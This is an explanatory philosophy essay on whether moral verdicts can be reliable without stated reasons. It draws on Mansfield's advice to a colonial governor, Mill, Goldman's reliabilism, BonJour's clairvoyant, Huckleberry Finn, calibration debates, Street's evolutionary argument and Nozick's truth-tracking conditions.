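# Can moral judgements be reliable without being explicitly justified?

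## What the question asks

A moral judgement usually consists of a verdict, such as "this act is wrong", and whatever the judge says or writes to support it. People often reach a verdict without giving reasons, give reasons that persuade nobody for a correct verdict, or argue well for a wrong one. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have all asked how far the quality of a verdict depends on the reasons given for it, and in particular whether someone can consistently judge correctly without being able to explain how.

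In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill tells a story about William Murray, Lord Mansfield, that he says nearly everyone knows. Mansfield was Chief Justice of the King's Bench, a senior English court, from 1756 to 1788 (Zajadło, *To Be a Judge!*, 2021). A man of practical good sense had become governor of a colony and had to preside in its court, with no legal education or experience as a judge. Mansfield advised him to give his decisions boldly, since they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, since they would almost certainly be wrong.

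The wording of Mansfield's advice varies. WIST's *Murray, William*, a page of collected quotations, cites John Cordy Jeaffreson's *A Book About Lawyers* (1867), in which Mansfield tells a governor bound for a West Indian island, "Your decisions may be right, but your reasons are sure to be wrong." Neuberger (2016) repeats that version in *Some thoughts on judicial reasoning across jurisdictions*, a lecture he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court. Dobson's article on planning law, *Tell it like it is*, has "probably" right and "certainly" wrong. Mansfield died in 1793, about fifty years before Mill's book and more than seventy before Jeaffreson's, so his exact words are known only by tradition. The difference matters because only "probably right" is a claim about how often the governor decides correctly, and the advice needs that claim. If his decisions merely may be right, he ought to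 be looking for help.

The governor was making legal decisions, but the story also applies to moral judgements because a man with no legal training has little to rely on except his sense of fair dealing.

Mill saw nothing mysterious in it. Where people have no definite maxims to steer by, he thought, they judge a new case by its likeness to old ones, and someone with wide experience can become very accurate this way while remaining unable to justify the results or teach the skill. His example is a dyer, famous for fine colours, whom a Scottish manufacturer hired from England to train the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful. The manufacturer wanted the handfuls turned into weights, so that a general rule would come out of them, and the dyer could not do it. On this account the governor is in the dyer's position. Past experience guides him, and any reason he offers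 is an afterthought, so a bad reason cannot be what led him to a good decision. (The comparison flatters the governor a little. A dyer sees the colour of every batch, whereas a judge may never learn that he was wrong.)

Mill still preferred a judge who had general principles drawn from his experience to an equally experienced one who had none. He called the lack of them a defect and "often a source of errors". Someone who reasons directly from old cases to a new one has little to keep him from being careless or favouring the answer he wants. Stating a general rule makes him consider everything else it would commit him to. Mill noted that rules carry a risk too, because people can turn a conclusion first drawn from thin evidence into a maxim and then stop checking it. He held that stating general principles is the most important aid to good judgement, but not essential to it.

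### Four things that can come apart

The advice to the governor separates decisions from reasons, but the question involves four distinct things: reaching a correct verdict, being entitled to hold it, being able to state reasons for it, and having reached it for those reasons. Suppose a servant complains to the governor that her master has kept back her wages. If he promised them, she did the work, and he wronged her by not paying, the correct verdict is for the servant.

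If the governor tosses a coin and it falls her way, he reaches the correct verdict with no entitlement to it at all.

Now suppose the master produces a forged receipt that would deceive any careful person, and two honest witnesses who are mistaken about what they saw. The governor finds for the master. The verdict is wrong, but he is entitled to it, he can state his reasons for it, and he reached it for exactly those reasons.

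Suppose instead that the governor has heard several hundred such quarrels. He finds for the servant because of something in the way the master answers, but he cannot say what it was. Philosophers disagree about whether he is entitled to his verdict. Reliabilists, who hold that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process behind it is, will say he is if his record is good. Others think he must have access to some reason for the verdict.

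In the final case, the governor detests the master so much that he would have ruled against him on any evidence. He writes an opinion that cites the promise, the work and the missing payment. The verdict is correct, and the reasons are good, much better than any the experienced governor could offer. But they did not produce the verdict, and if the master had paid, the governor would have found other reasons for the same result. His verdicts are not truth-tracking, meaning that they do not change when the morally relevant facts change the right answer.

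Someone who had only the court's papers would rank this last governor above the experienced one, which is the trouble with using stated reasons to test judgement. A remark about Mansfield himself, printed at the head of Zajadło's book, shows the same problem. Edward Thurlow, a Lord Chancellor of the time, said admiringly that Mansfield was a surprising man who was right ninety-nine times out of a hundred, and that when he was wrong, ninety-nine men out of a hundred could not discover it. But when a judge can argue that well, his mistakes are hard to find.

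How common the last kind of case is among ordinary people is an empirical question. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that people reach most everyday moral verdicts first and usually reason consciously afterwards to defend them, as a lawyer would. Musschenga (2010) sets out this view in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements* and notes that both psychologists and philosophers have criticised it. Some people hold to a verdict while admitting that they can give no reasons for it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Even if Haidt is right about the order, a reason that someone thinks of afterwards may still be a good one, though it cannot be evidence of how they reached the verdict.

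A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and answers in text. If asked about the servant's wages, it will typically give a verdict and fluent reasons in one reply. The fluency doesn't show whether the verdict is correct or whether the reasons influenced it.

### Two meanings of "justification"

The phrase "the justification of a moral judgement" is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of confusion. Cullity (2006), in *As You Were?*, distinguishes two meanings. A constitutive justification is whatever makes the judgement true. If an act is wrong because of the distress it causes, the distress is the constitutive justification. An epistemic justification is a particular person's warrant for making the judgement. In the wages case, the broken promise is the constitutive justification, and the ledger and the testimony provide the epistemic one.

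A person can have a warrant for believing that an act is wrong when nothing makes it wrong. In Cullity's example, someone has good grounds for believing that an act causes distress, and so for believing that it is wrong, when in fact it causes none. Something can also make an act wrong when the person who condemns it has no warrant for doing so, like the governor with his coin.

Justifying a verdict explicitly also requires someone to put the justification into words. If the master wronged the servant, something made his conduct wrong, whether or not anybody has ever said what. Every correct verdict therefore has a constitutive justification, and the question is whether a judge needs to be able to state it, or to state his own warrant, in order to be entitled to his verdicts. A separate question is whether he needs to be able to do so in order to get them right.

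Mill argued that experience can support a conclusion about one case even if nobody has drawn the general conclusion it would equally support. He compared this to a man giving away sixpence. The man uses the same power that would let him give away his whole fortune, but he need not assert that power, even to himself, for the gift to be lawful. The comparison is good but limited, because the man must own the sixpence, and it is in doubt whether the governor's experience gives him the power to judge.

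The ambiguity also affects what Mansfield could have meant by "wrong" reasons. The governor might name the wrong feature of the master's conduct, saying it was wrong because the master was rude when it was wrong because he broke a promise. He might name the right feature but cite evidence that does not establish it. Or he might misreport what led him to his judgement. These are mistakes about ethics, evidence and himself, and a test that detects one can easily miss the other two.

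### Intuition, deliberation and reliability

Haidt, as quoted by Musschenga, defines moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". The judgment comes with a feeling of approval or dislike, and the person is not aware of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn an inference. "Intuition" also has a wider meaning, which is more convenient here: a verdict, or a sense that something is so, that its holder has not consciously inferred from other beliefs. An intuition in this wider sense need not be sudden or emotional.

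Many philosophers use "intuition" for something that can justify a belief. Musschenga describes two main accounts. Robert Audi and Russ Shafer-Landau treat an intuition as an understanding of a self-evident proposition, and they hold that this understanding is enough to justify believing it. Michael Huemer treats it as a state in which something seems true, much as things seem a certain way in perception or memory. George Bealer, who shares Huemer's view, points out that people can have a belief without the matching intuition, or the intuition without the belief. People believe that Rome is the capital of Italy without intuiting it, and the axioms of naive set theory still seem true to people who know that they lead to contradiction. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that a psychological theory of how intuitions arise and a philosophical theory of when they justify are independent of each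 other. Calling a verdict an intuition, in the wide sense, doesn't count for or against it.

Deliberation means weighing considerations before reaching a verdict, whether or not the person can explain the weighing afterwards. It often contrasts with intuition, but the psychologists Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren, whom Musschenga discusses, distinguish quick intuitions from those that follow a long period of unconscious thought. A governor could also consciously consider a case for a week and still not be able to say what decided it. A person's inability to give reasons is therefore poor evidence that they didn't deliberate.

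Reliability is the share of correct verdicts that a way of judging produces over a stated range of cases and circumstances. It is a property of the way of judging, not of any single verdict, so the lucky coin is not reliable. The range has to be stated because reliability depends on it. The governor might decide 95% of wage disputes correctly but only 60% of inheritance disputes, where he does not know the local customs. He would then be right 91.5% of the time if 90% of his cases concerned wages and the rest inheritance, but only 77.5% of the time if they were evenly split, even though his skill would be the same.

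A judge can also get a high share of verdicts right without considering the details of each case. If masters are at fault in 90 of every 100 complaints in a colony, a governor who always finds for the servant is right 90% of the time. He would do very badly in a colony where masters were rarely at fault. This is a reason to ask whether judgements track the truth, as well as what share of them are correct.

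### What "accurate" can mean

All of this assumes that there is a correct verdict to reach. Philosophers disagree about what it means for a moral verdict to be correct, which is a question in metaethics.

Moral realists hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks of them, and that a moral judgement is accurate when it matches those facts. Cullity describes one version that identifies moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what helps people to cooperate, and another that takes them to be facts about reasonable terms of cooperation and denies that these reduce to anything the natural sciences study. On either version, a judgement can match the facts even if the person making it cannot justify it. Realists have more difficulty explaining how someone who cannot give reasons comes to be sensitive to such facts.

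For a constructivist, a correct verdict is one that a suitable procedure would endorse. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed a well-known procedure, which is to consider what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Here too the governor can be accurate without stating a justification, since his verdicts may match the outcome of a procedure that he has never gone through and could not describe. The exception is when the procedure is an actual exchange of reasons among the people concerned, as some constructivists hold. The governor may then guess how the exchange would end, but nothing settles which verdict is correct until somebody has stated some reasons.

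Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts. Calling the master's conduct wrong might express disapproval, or something closer to a command. Many expressivists still think that moral judgements can be accurate. They say that calling a verdict correct is a way of endorsing it, and that people can have attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes. For example, people trust the disapproval of someone informed and impartial more than that of someone tired or bribed. An expressivist can therefore ask whether the governor's judgements are mostly correct, and whether that depends on the reasons he gives. The answer will come from within a moral outlook, as expressivists think every answer to such questions does.

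The question doesn't apply if no moral claim is ever true, as error theorists hold. It still applies on the three other views, because each allows that someone's verdict can be wrong, and nothing about that possibility guarantees that people who explain their verdicts well will be wrong less often than people who explain them badly.

Measuring the gap is harder. Musschenga imagines doctors who must give a donor heart to one of several patients and who agree that it should go to whoever needs it most. One could then check whether quick or careful judgement more often picks out the neediest patient. He contrasts this with decisions about genetically modifying animals to produce medicines, where people do not agree on the criteria and so cannot say afterwards which judgement was better. He concludes that nobody can prove intuitive thinking superior in the moral domain. His examples do not support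 so broad a conclusion, since the donor heart is a moral case and he allows that it could be tested. Even when the doctors agree, they might all be wrong to consider only need and ignore how long each patient would live with the new heart. It seems right to conclude only that reliability can be estimated where people share a standard, that the estimate is only as good as the standard, and that applying it to disputed cases assumes the same skill is at work in both.

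## Philosophical arguments on whether a sound judgement needs reasons

When the experienced governor rules for the servant but cannot say why, his verdict seems to lack something that a well-argued opinion has. Philosophers who think he may still be entitled to it usually rely on a general theory of what makes any belief justified, moral or not.

### Goldman's reliabilism

Many philosophers have assumed that someone with a justified belief knows what justifies it and can say so. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, made no such assumption. His argument runs roughly as follows:

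1. Whether a belief is justified depends on what causes the person to hold it.
2. The causes that people regard as bad ones, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often produce false beliefs. The causes that they regard as good ones, such as perception, memory and sound reasoning, mostly produce true beliefs.
3. The best explanation of this pattern is that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it.
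4. A person can use a reliable process without being able to describe it or show that it is reliable.
5. So a person can have a justified belief without being able to state a justification for it.

To show that the causes of a belief matter, Goldman describes people who believe something that cannot be false, but for silly reasons. Nelson, for example, accepts a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Nobody would call his belief justified, and the only thing wrong with it is how he arrived at it. To show that reliability matters, Goldman points out that beliefs are better justified when they are formed in more reliable ways. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that he saw one than someone who glimpsed it from far away, and distant glimpses are wrong more often.

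Goldman's main example of a person who cannot state a justification is someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has forgotten it. This is weaker than what the governor needs, since the person once had reasons he could have given. Goldman's passing remark about savants is more useful, because they reach correct answers by mental operations they cannot report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, David Armstrong had already made a simpler comparison in 1973, between a belief that reliably indicates the truth and a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

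Goldman's theory also allows for justified mistakes. Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, so he requires only that the reasoning usually lead to true conclusions when the premises are true, and that the person be justified in believing the premises. The governor deceived by the forged receipt meets both conditions, since he was entitled to think it genuine and reasoned well from it.

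However, reliability alone is not enough to justify a belief. Goldman imagines that Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that almost all his memories of being seven are mistaken. Jones continues to believe what he remembers. His memory works well, but Goldman denies that these beliefs are justified, because Jones has evidence that would make him give them up if he used it properly. A governor who cannot explain his verdicts may therefore be entitled to them, but not if he ignores the fact that a higher court keeps reversing him.

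One remaining difficulty is what philosophers call the generality problem. The governor's method can be described as deciding by feel, or as deciding a wage dispute by feel after hearing several hundred of them. The method under the second description is probably much more reliable than under the first. Goldman admitted that he could not say precisely which description should be used to assess reliability. He suggested that the relevant processes are ones that can work on any subject matter. If so, the governor may not have a separate moral sense with its own success rate, only general abilities that he also uses on other things.

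### Moral verdicts without inference

Russ Shafer-Landau applied reliabilism to moral belief in *Moral Realism* (2003). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks some general principles are self-evident, for example that it is wrong to take pleasure in another's pain or to punish the innocent. These principles hold only if other things are equal, so they do not entail a verdict on any particular act. On his view, even the wrongness of blowing up the earth tomorrow is not self-evident, but people can still know it by applying generally reliable methods of moral thought, without inferring it from anything. He compares this with the practical expertise of mechanics and teachers of Latin.

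The argument has two premises: a belief is justified if a reliable process produces it and the believer has not neglected evidence against it, and some ways of reaching moral verdicts are reliable. It follows that some moral verdicts are justified even though nobody has inferred them from reasons. Almost all the doubt concerns the second premise, and Shafer-Landau accepts that people may never be able to know whether their own ways of reaching moral verdicts are reliable.

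The reviewer finds it hard to believe that moral truths could be beyond everyone's reach. There may well be facts about distant stars that nobody can discover, but the reviewer thinks morality is more like table setting, where it makes little sense to speak of an undetectably correct way to lay out knives and forks. This objection counts against Shafer-Landau's realism more than his reliabilism, since a constructivist could agree that reliable judges have justified verdicts while denying that moral truths could be undiscoverable.

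Two other views, both easily confused with reliabilism, also allow verdicts without supporting reasons. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that principles such as the duty to keep promises are self-evident to a mature person who thinks about them. Stratton-Lake, in *Intuition, Self-evidence, and understanding*, credits Robert Audi with doing the most to defend and develop this tradition. On Audi's account, understanding is enough, and the believer's track record is irrelevant. This is little help to the governor, who needs to be entitled to a verdict about one particular master, because Ross thought that nobody has the same certainty about particular cases, where duties often conflict. Another drawback, which Musschenga takes from the philosopher Matthew Bedke, is that only truths can be self-evident, so a mistaken intuition would not count as an intuition.

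Michael Huemer's view is more permissive. In *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), he argues that if something seems true to a person, that alone gives him some justification for believing it, unless he has grounds for doubt. Suppose another governor grew up in a family that despised foreigners, and it seems to him that foreign litigants are in the wrong. On Huemer's view, he has some justification for his verdicts until he has reason to distrust them, whereas on Goldman's he has none, because prejudice is an unreliable way to decide cases. Huemer may be right about what justifies people's beliefs, but that would not show that their verdicts are usually correct. Of these views, only Goldman's reliabilism makes justification depend on accuracy.

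### Huckleberry Finn

The example philosophers discuss most often on this question comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he can't tell them the truth. He says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox aboard. Afterwards he is sure he has done wrong, and he blames his upbringing.

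Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), reads Huck's decision not to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All the reasons Huck can think of favour turning Jim in. He has only a feeling against it, and he follows that feeling out of what he regards as weakness. Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies, though he does not think sympathy is always right. Sympathy can, for example, stop a parent from holding a child still for a necessary injection.

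Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On the raft, Huck has seen Jim hope, worry and grieve, and has come to see him as a person much like himself, although he has never put this into words. This keeps him from betraying Jim in the canoe. Jim's humanity is also the reason betraying him would be wrong, so Huck does the right thing for the right reason without recognising it as a reason.

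Whether Huck is reliable depends on whether Bennett or Arpaly is right. On Bennett's reading, he would probably also protect a friendly fugitive who had killed someone and meant to do it again, and he might abandon an innocent one he disliked. On Arpaly's reading, his conduct is closer to truth-tracking because it depends on something that bears on what he ought to do. In the novel, Huck pities people rather indiscriminately. He is sorry for a gang of murderers stranded on a wrecked steamboat, and for two swindlers whom a crowd has tarred and feathered, even though one of them has sold Jim. This fits Bennett's reading better, although it isn't obvious that the pity was misplaced.

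Unlike the governor, Huck reaches the wrong verdict. He thinks he ought to turn Jim in, and only his action is right, so he is not an example of someone who reaches correct verdicts without reasons. But if Arpaly is right, Huck does show that a person can respond to morally relevant facts that appear nowhere in their stated reasons, and the governor would need that ability.

### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour offered a famous counterexample to reliabilism in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). He imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day, Norman's clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City.

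BonJour denies that Norman is justified. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to think so. If he doesn't, he has no reason to keep a belief that came to him from no apparent source, and its truth is an accident from his point of view. Many people share this reaction. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts clairvoyance among the three most important problems for Goldman and takes it to show that forming a belief reliably is not enough to justify it.

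Laurence BonJour's example of Norman describes a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he has this power. In a moral version, a young clerk who has never heard a case is put in charge of a court. Verdicts simply occur to him, and they are nearly always correct. If Norman's beliefs are not justified, it is hard to see why the clerk's verdicts would be.

Goldman replied in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that Norman does have evidence that he is not clairvoyant. If he were, he would surely have noticed by now that he had odd beliefs which turned out to be true. He has not, so he ought to conclude that he lacks the power and give up his belief about the President. Goldman treated Jones's case the same way. The argument works well for an adult who has had many years to notice, but less well if the President's whereabouts are the first thing Norman has ever "seen".

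Other reliabilists concede that reliability alone justifies only some kinds of non-inferential belief, such as beliefs from the ordinary senses. Goldman's paper also suggests a reply. Animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, yet it seems absurd to deny that a child is justified in believing that the dog is in the kitchen. Anyone who thinks Norman needs a reason to trust his clairvoyance therefore has to explain why the child doesn't need one to trust her eyes.

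BonJour's objection is weaker against the experienced governor than against Norman or the clerk. BonJour asks for a reason to think that the belief is likely to be true, and a good record is such a reason. The governor might know that appeals against him nearly always fail, or that people who win in his court are seldom later found to have lied. He would then have a reason to trust himself, even if he had no idea what made him find for the servant. So even if BonJour is right, the governor may only need reasons to think that he is a good judge, rather than reasons for each verdict. Someone else could collect those reasons for him.

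Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks informed adults ought to know that many moral beliefs are false, because people disagree, are partial to themselves and change their verdicts when somebody rewords the case. He compares a moral belief with a glass of wine. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California comes from there. Someone who buys a glass in California and knows nothing else about it should think it 60% likely to be Californian. Even if it tastes strongly Californian to him, he should not raise the figure unless he is an experienced taster. Similarly, a person who knows that moral beliefs are often wrong should not trust a particular one until he has evidence that it belongs to a more accurate class. With that evidence, he can infer that the belief is probably true, so it is no longer an unsupported intuition. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* presents the argument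 as a dilemma: either people have reason to think that some of their moral beliefs are reliably formed, or they have no such reason and the beliefs are unjustified.

The argument's weak point is that nobody has a figure for moral beliefs that corresponds to the 60%. Studies of bias show what can lead people astray but don't measure how often it does. It is also odd to treat the belief that killing for fun is wrong as a random draw from a mixed batch. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that this belief is safe, and that noticing this is the confirmation he wants.

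Much of this disagreement is only apparent. Goldman accepts that people who have evidence of their own unreliability cannot ignore it. Sinnott-Armstrong adds that every informed adult now has such evidence. Musschenga suggests a moderate requirement, that people show they are aware of what can distort their intuitions and are willing to reconsider when there is evidence of distortion. The governor could meet this requirement without being able to explain any verdict.

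### Checking a moral sense

All of this assumes that somebody could find out whether a judge is reliable. In a 1998 paper, the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that nobody can find this out for philosophical intuitions in general, and his argument applies to moral ones. Irikefe sets out the argument in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had created them. The proper answer was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at things whose size and shape people already knew and seeing what distortions it introduced.

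To calibrate moral intuition in this way, people would need correct answers reached by some other route. They could not use experts' intuitions, since nobody has calibrated those either. Testing intuition on cases where everyone already agrees would be pointless. A complete and well-supported moral theory would provide the answers, but anyone who had one could consult it instead of relying on intuition. Cummins concluded that philosophical intuition can be calibrated only when it is not needed.

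Agreement among independent judges is evidence that they are reliable only if there is some other reason to think they do better than chance. Suppose two judges decide yes-or-no cases independently, and each is right 80% of the time. They will agree in 68% of cases and be right in about 94% of those. Two judges who are each right only 20% of the time will also agree in 68% of cases, but they will be wrong in about 94% of those. Someone who knows only how often the judges agree can't tell the good pair from the bad one.

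In practice judges are seldom independent, because they have often grown up with the same prejudices. Cameron (2014), in *A Feminist Defense of Moderate Moral Intuitionism*, takes seriously the worry that powerful social forces may distort people's moral intuitions and also impair their ability to tell which ones are distorted. Cameron's remedy draws on tests for intuitions proposed by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, but treats them as values to weigh rather than pass-or-fail requirements. This remedy may remove some errors, but it cannot show how many remain.

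Another response is to identify causes of distortion. Tersman (2007) observes in *Fresh Air?* that we can discount a very drunk man's report of a UFO landing without knowing whether one landed. Likewise, we can distrust a judge who took a bribe without knowing who should have won the lawsuit. The difficulty is deciding what else counts as a distortion. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that emotional reactions make some moral intuitions untrustworthy, but Tersman replies that a judge may need empathy to discover whose interests are at stake. He also doubts whether findings about gut feelings in other fields carry over to morality, where people may have no independent access to the truth.

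Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, asks whether people who consult their intuitions act rightly more often than people who toss a coin. Many people feel disgust when they watch open-heart surgery, and their disgust is no evidence that the surgery is wrong. But they don't have the intuition that it is wrong either, so the emotions that do produce moral intuitions may differ from this disgust in some important way. Killoren doubts that psychologists could show intuition to be worthless just by describing how it works. Whatever mechanism they find, the intuitions it produces will seem plausible to the people who have them. He adds that this plausibility is no evidence that the intuitions are true.

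Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes a way to assess moral beliefs without independent answers to check them against. If the same psychological process produces both moral and non-moral beliefs, researchers can measure its accuracy on the non-moral ones and infer its accuracy on the moral ones. His example is Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, investments and love, but insists that it has never misled him about freezing his head. Clearly he should not be reassured, given how often it has misled him elsewhere. Inferences of this kind can also support trusting a process. In 1676 Ole Rømer used telescopic observations of Jupiter's moon Io to estimate the speed of light, and came within 30% of the true figure. He had to trust what the telescope showed of Jupiter centuries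 before spacecraft could confirm it.

This is the most promising answer to Cummins, and it would apply to part of what the governor does. If he can tell when a master is lying about a debt, others can check that against the ledger. It is unclear whether the rest of his judgement comes from equally general abilities. If people have a capacity they use only for telling right from wrong, it has no non-moral record to examine. In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012) looked for ways to calibrate philosophical intuitions by extending results from one area to another. They found no good option yet, though they thought one might emerge. Irikefe argues that philosophers can already calibrate their intuitions.

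Irikefe also replies that Cummins's standard would rule out eyesight. An optician who tests a patient's vision with a chart has to read the chart too, so the optician's eyes need testing, as do the eyes of whoever tests them, and so on. Touch can confirm what we see, but nobody has certified touch from outside either. Memory is in the same position, since anyone who checks a memory against a diary must remember what the diary said long enough to compare them.

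Irikefe is right that nobody can demand a check from wholly outside human judgement. But sight and touch work through different organs and could easily have contradicted each other all the time, so the fact that they mostly agree is real evidence that they are reliable. The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that intuition divides into separate sources in this way. Moral verdicts can be compared with moral principles, and they sometimes conflict, but a person can bring all of them into line and still be wrong. A review of Kieran Setiya's *Knowing Right from Wrong* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his version of this objection: if coherence were enough, people with perfectly coherent but false moral beliefs would be fully justified, and others could dismiss them only by presuming, without grounds, to be more reliable themselves. The comparison with perception therefore answers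 the claim that moral intuition could not possibly be reliable, but it provides no evidence that moral intuition is reliable.

### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street argues that moral realists in particular struggle to explain how anyone's moral judgements could be reliable. Her paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) begins from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People who cared for their children left more descendants than people who didn't, and most people now think that parents ought to care for their children. If humans had evolved more as lions did, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing other men's offspring.

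Street asks realists how natural selection is related to moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If there is no relation, selection has shaped people's values independently of those truths, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values were correct. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. But caring for children would have helped them do so whether or not it was right, so biologists can explain why people value it without mentioning moral truth.

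Tersman calls an explanation of this kind "debunking" and illustrates it with a murder trial. After a gunman killed Olof Palme, the Swedish Prime Minister, a court convicted Christer Pettersson, mainly because Palme's widow had picked him out of a line-up. The appeal court acquitted him when it emerged that, before the line-up, she had received information that pointed to him. She might still have been right, but the information could explain her choice even if he was innocent, so her choice was now only weak evidence of his guilt.

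Street concludes that realism is false and that moral truths depend in some way on what people value. She does not conclude that everyone's moral judgements are unreliable. If moral truths depend on what people value, that would explain why people's values often fit the truth. Her argument therefore threatens the governor's reliability only if realism is correct.

In reply, Shafer-Landau (2012) defends realism in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*. He argues that natural selection has not influenced many of the moral beliefs that people have the best initial grounds for holding, and that people can use these beliefs to assess the ones it has influenced. One example might be the belief that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a cousin's, since holding it does not obviously help a person leave more descendants. Someone who accepts this belief has a basis for criticising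 the tendency to favour relatives. Shafer-Landau also distinguishes five ways of understanding the charge that accurate moral belief would be a massive coincidence, and argues that each has serious problems.

The reply is good if selection did not influence some moral beliefs. Street can object that people usually reach such beliefs by reasoning from others that selection did shape, such as the belief that a cousin's suffering matters. Even a belief that selection did not influence needs some reason to be thought true, and Shafer-Landau begins by presuming that many of them have one. The realist then faces Cummins's problem again, which is to find something to check these beliefs against.

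Arguments like these can settle whether reliability could be enough to justify a verdict. If Goldman is right, it could be, provided the judge hasn't neglected evidence against his own judgement. If BonJour is right, the judge also needs some reason to trust his own record. But Goldman's theory would be just as true if every governor judged badly, so we can test Mansfield's prediction that this governor's decisions would probably be right only by looking at the decisions.

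## What contradictory verdicts show about accuracy

Suppose two of the governor's decisions conflict. In March he ruled for a servant whose master had not paid the wages he promised her. In June he ruled against another servant, although her case was the same in every way that matters. At least one of these decisions is wrong, and we can see this without a moral theory or the governor's reasons. It is harder to say what the conflict implies about his other decisions.

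### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of what it means for a belief to follow the facts. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a chapter abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, argues that a person knows something if it is true, he believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- **Sensitivity:** if it were not true, he would not believe it.
- **Adherence:** if it were true, he would believe it.

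Nozick borrows an example to show that a belief can be true and sensitive but lack adherence. Somebody kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it but then all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and still believes the report. His belief is sensitive because he would not have believed the dictator was dead if nobody had killed him. But he could easily have read a denial and believed that instead, so his belief lacks adherence. Nozick says that a belief tracks the truth when it meets both conditions.

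The conditions have to hold the person's method fixed. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, retell Nozick's story of a grandmother who sees that her grandson looks well and concludes that he is. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, and she would have believed them. She could still be a good judge of his health when she can see him, so we should ask what she would have concluded by looking at him if he had been ill.

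Sensitivity is a good test of a verdict about a particular master. The governor who detests the master fails it, because he would have ruled against the master even if the master had paid the wages.

Sensitivity is a poor test of the basic moral truths behind such verdicts. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe these as truths of the form "anything with these non-moral features is wrong". They are necessary truths, because two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. On the standard treatment of "if" sentences, a sentence that supposes something impossible is automatically true. Suppose it is a basic truth that torturing someone purely for fun is wrong. Then the sensitivity condition, "if it were not wrong, I would not believe it was", is true of everyone who believes it, including a man who got the belief from a fortune cookie. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies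 and Necessary Truths*, describe this as a well-known problem for accounts of knowledge that rely on sensitivity. The man might still fail the adherence test, since he could easily have opened a different cookie.

The usual solution is to keep the basic moral truths fixed and change the facts of the case. Nozick did this when he extended his theory from beliefs to right actions. *Nozick's Philosophical Explanations* (2019), a university course handout, explains that he asked what people would do if the ordinary facts that make an act right were different, not what they would do after "some grand moral change in the universe". Clarke-Doane and Baras apply the same idea to the belief that Hitler was wicked. If he had not been wicked, he would have behaved differently, and people would presumably have judged him differently.

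The repair gives a test that somebody could carry out on the governor. They could change the case so that the master has paid, or the servant never did the work, and see whether the governor's verdict changes. They could then change the master's accent, or let him speak first, and see whether the verdict stays the same.

This test works only if whoever runs it already knows which facts are morally relevant. A governor in a slaveholding colony might respond perfectly to every detail of who had bought each slave and from whom, and an examiner who thought that ownership settled the matter would give him a perfect score.

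Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, suggests another repair, which keeps the test for necessary truths. He thinks people who ask whether their own beliefs are true only by luck should consider every possibility they cannot definitively rule out by thought alone, even if some are in fact impossible. For example, a person who cannot rule out that only suffering matters can ask whether she would still believe in keeping promises if that were so. If her upbringing would have given her the belief anyway, she faces much the same problem that Street raised for moral realists. Clarke-Doane and Baras think this reasoning proves too much, because people's most basic beliefs about other subjects, such as how conscious experience depends on the brain, would fail in the same way. Whoever is right, an experimenter can use only the other repair, which is to change the facts of the case.

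### Safety and how broadly to describe a method

Other philosophers ask whether the person could easily have been wrong. They call a belief safe if the person could not easily have formed a false one in the same way. The governor who tosses a coin has an unsafe belief even when the coin gives the right answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, the main defenders of this idea are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa.

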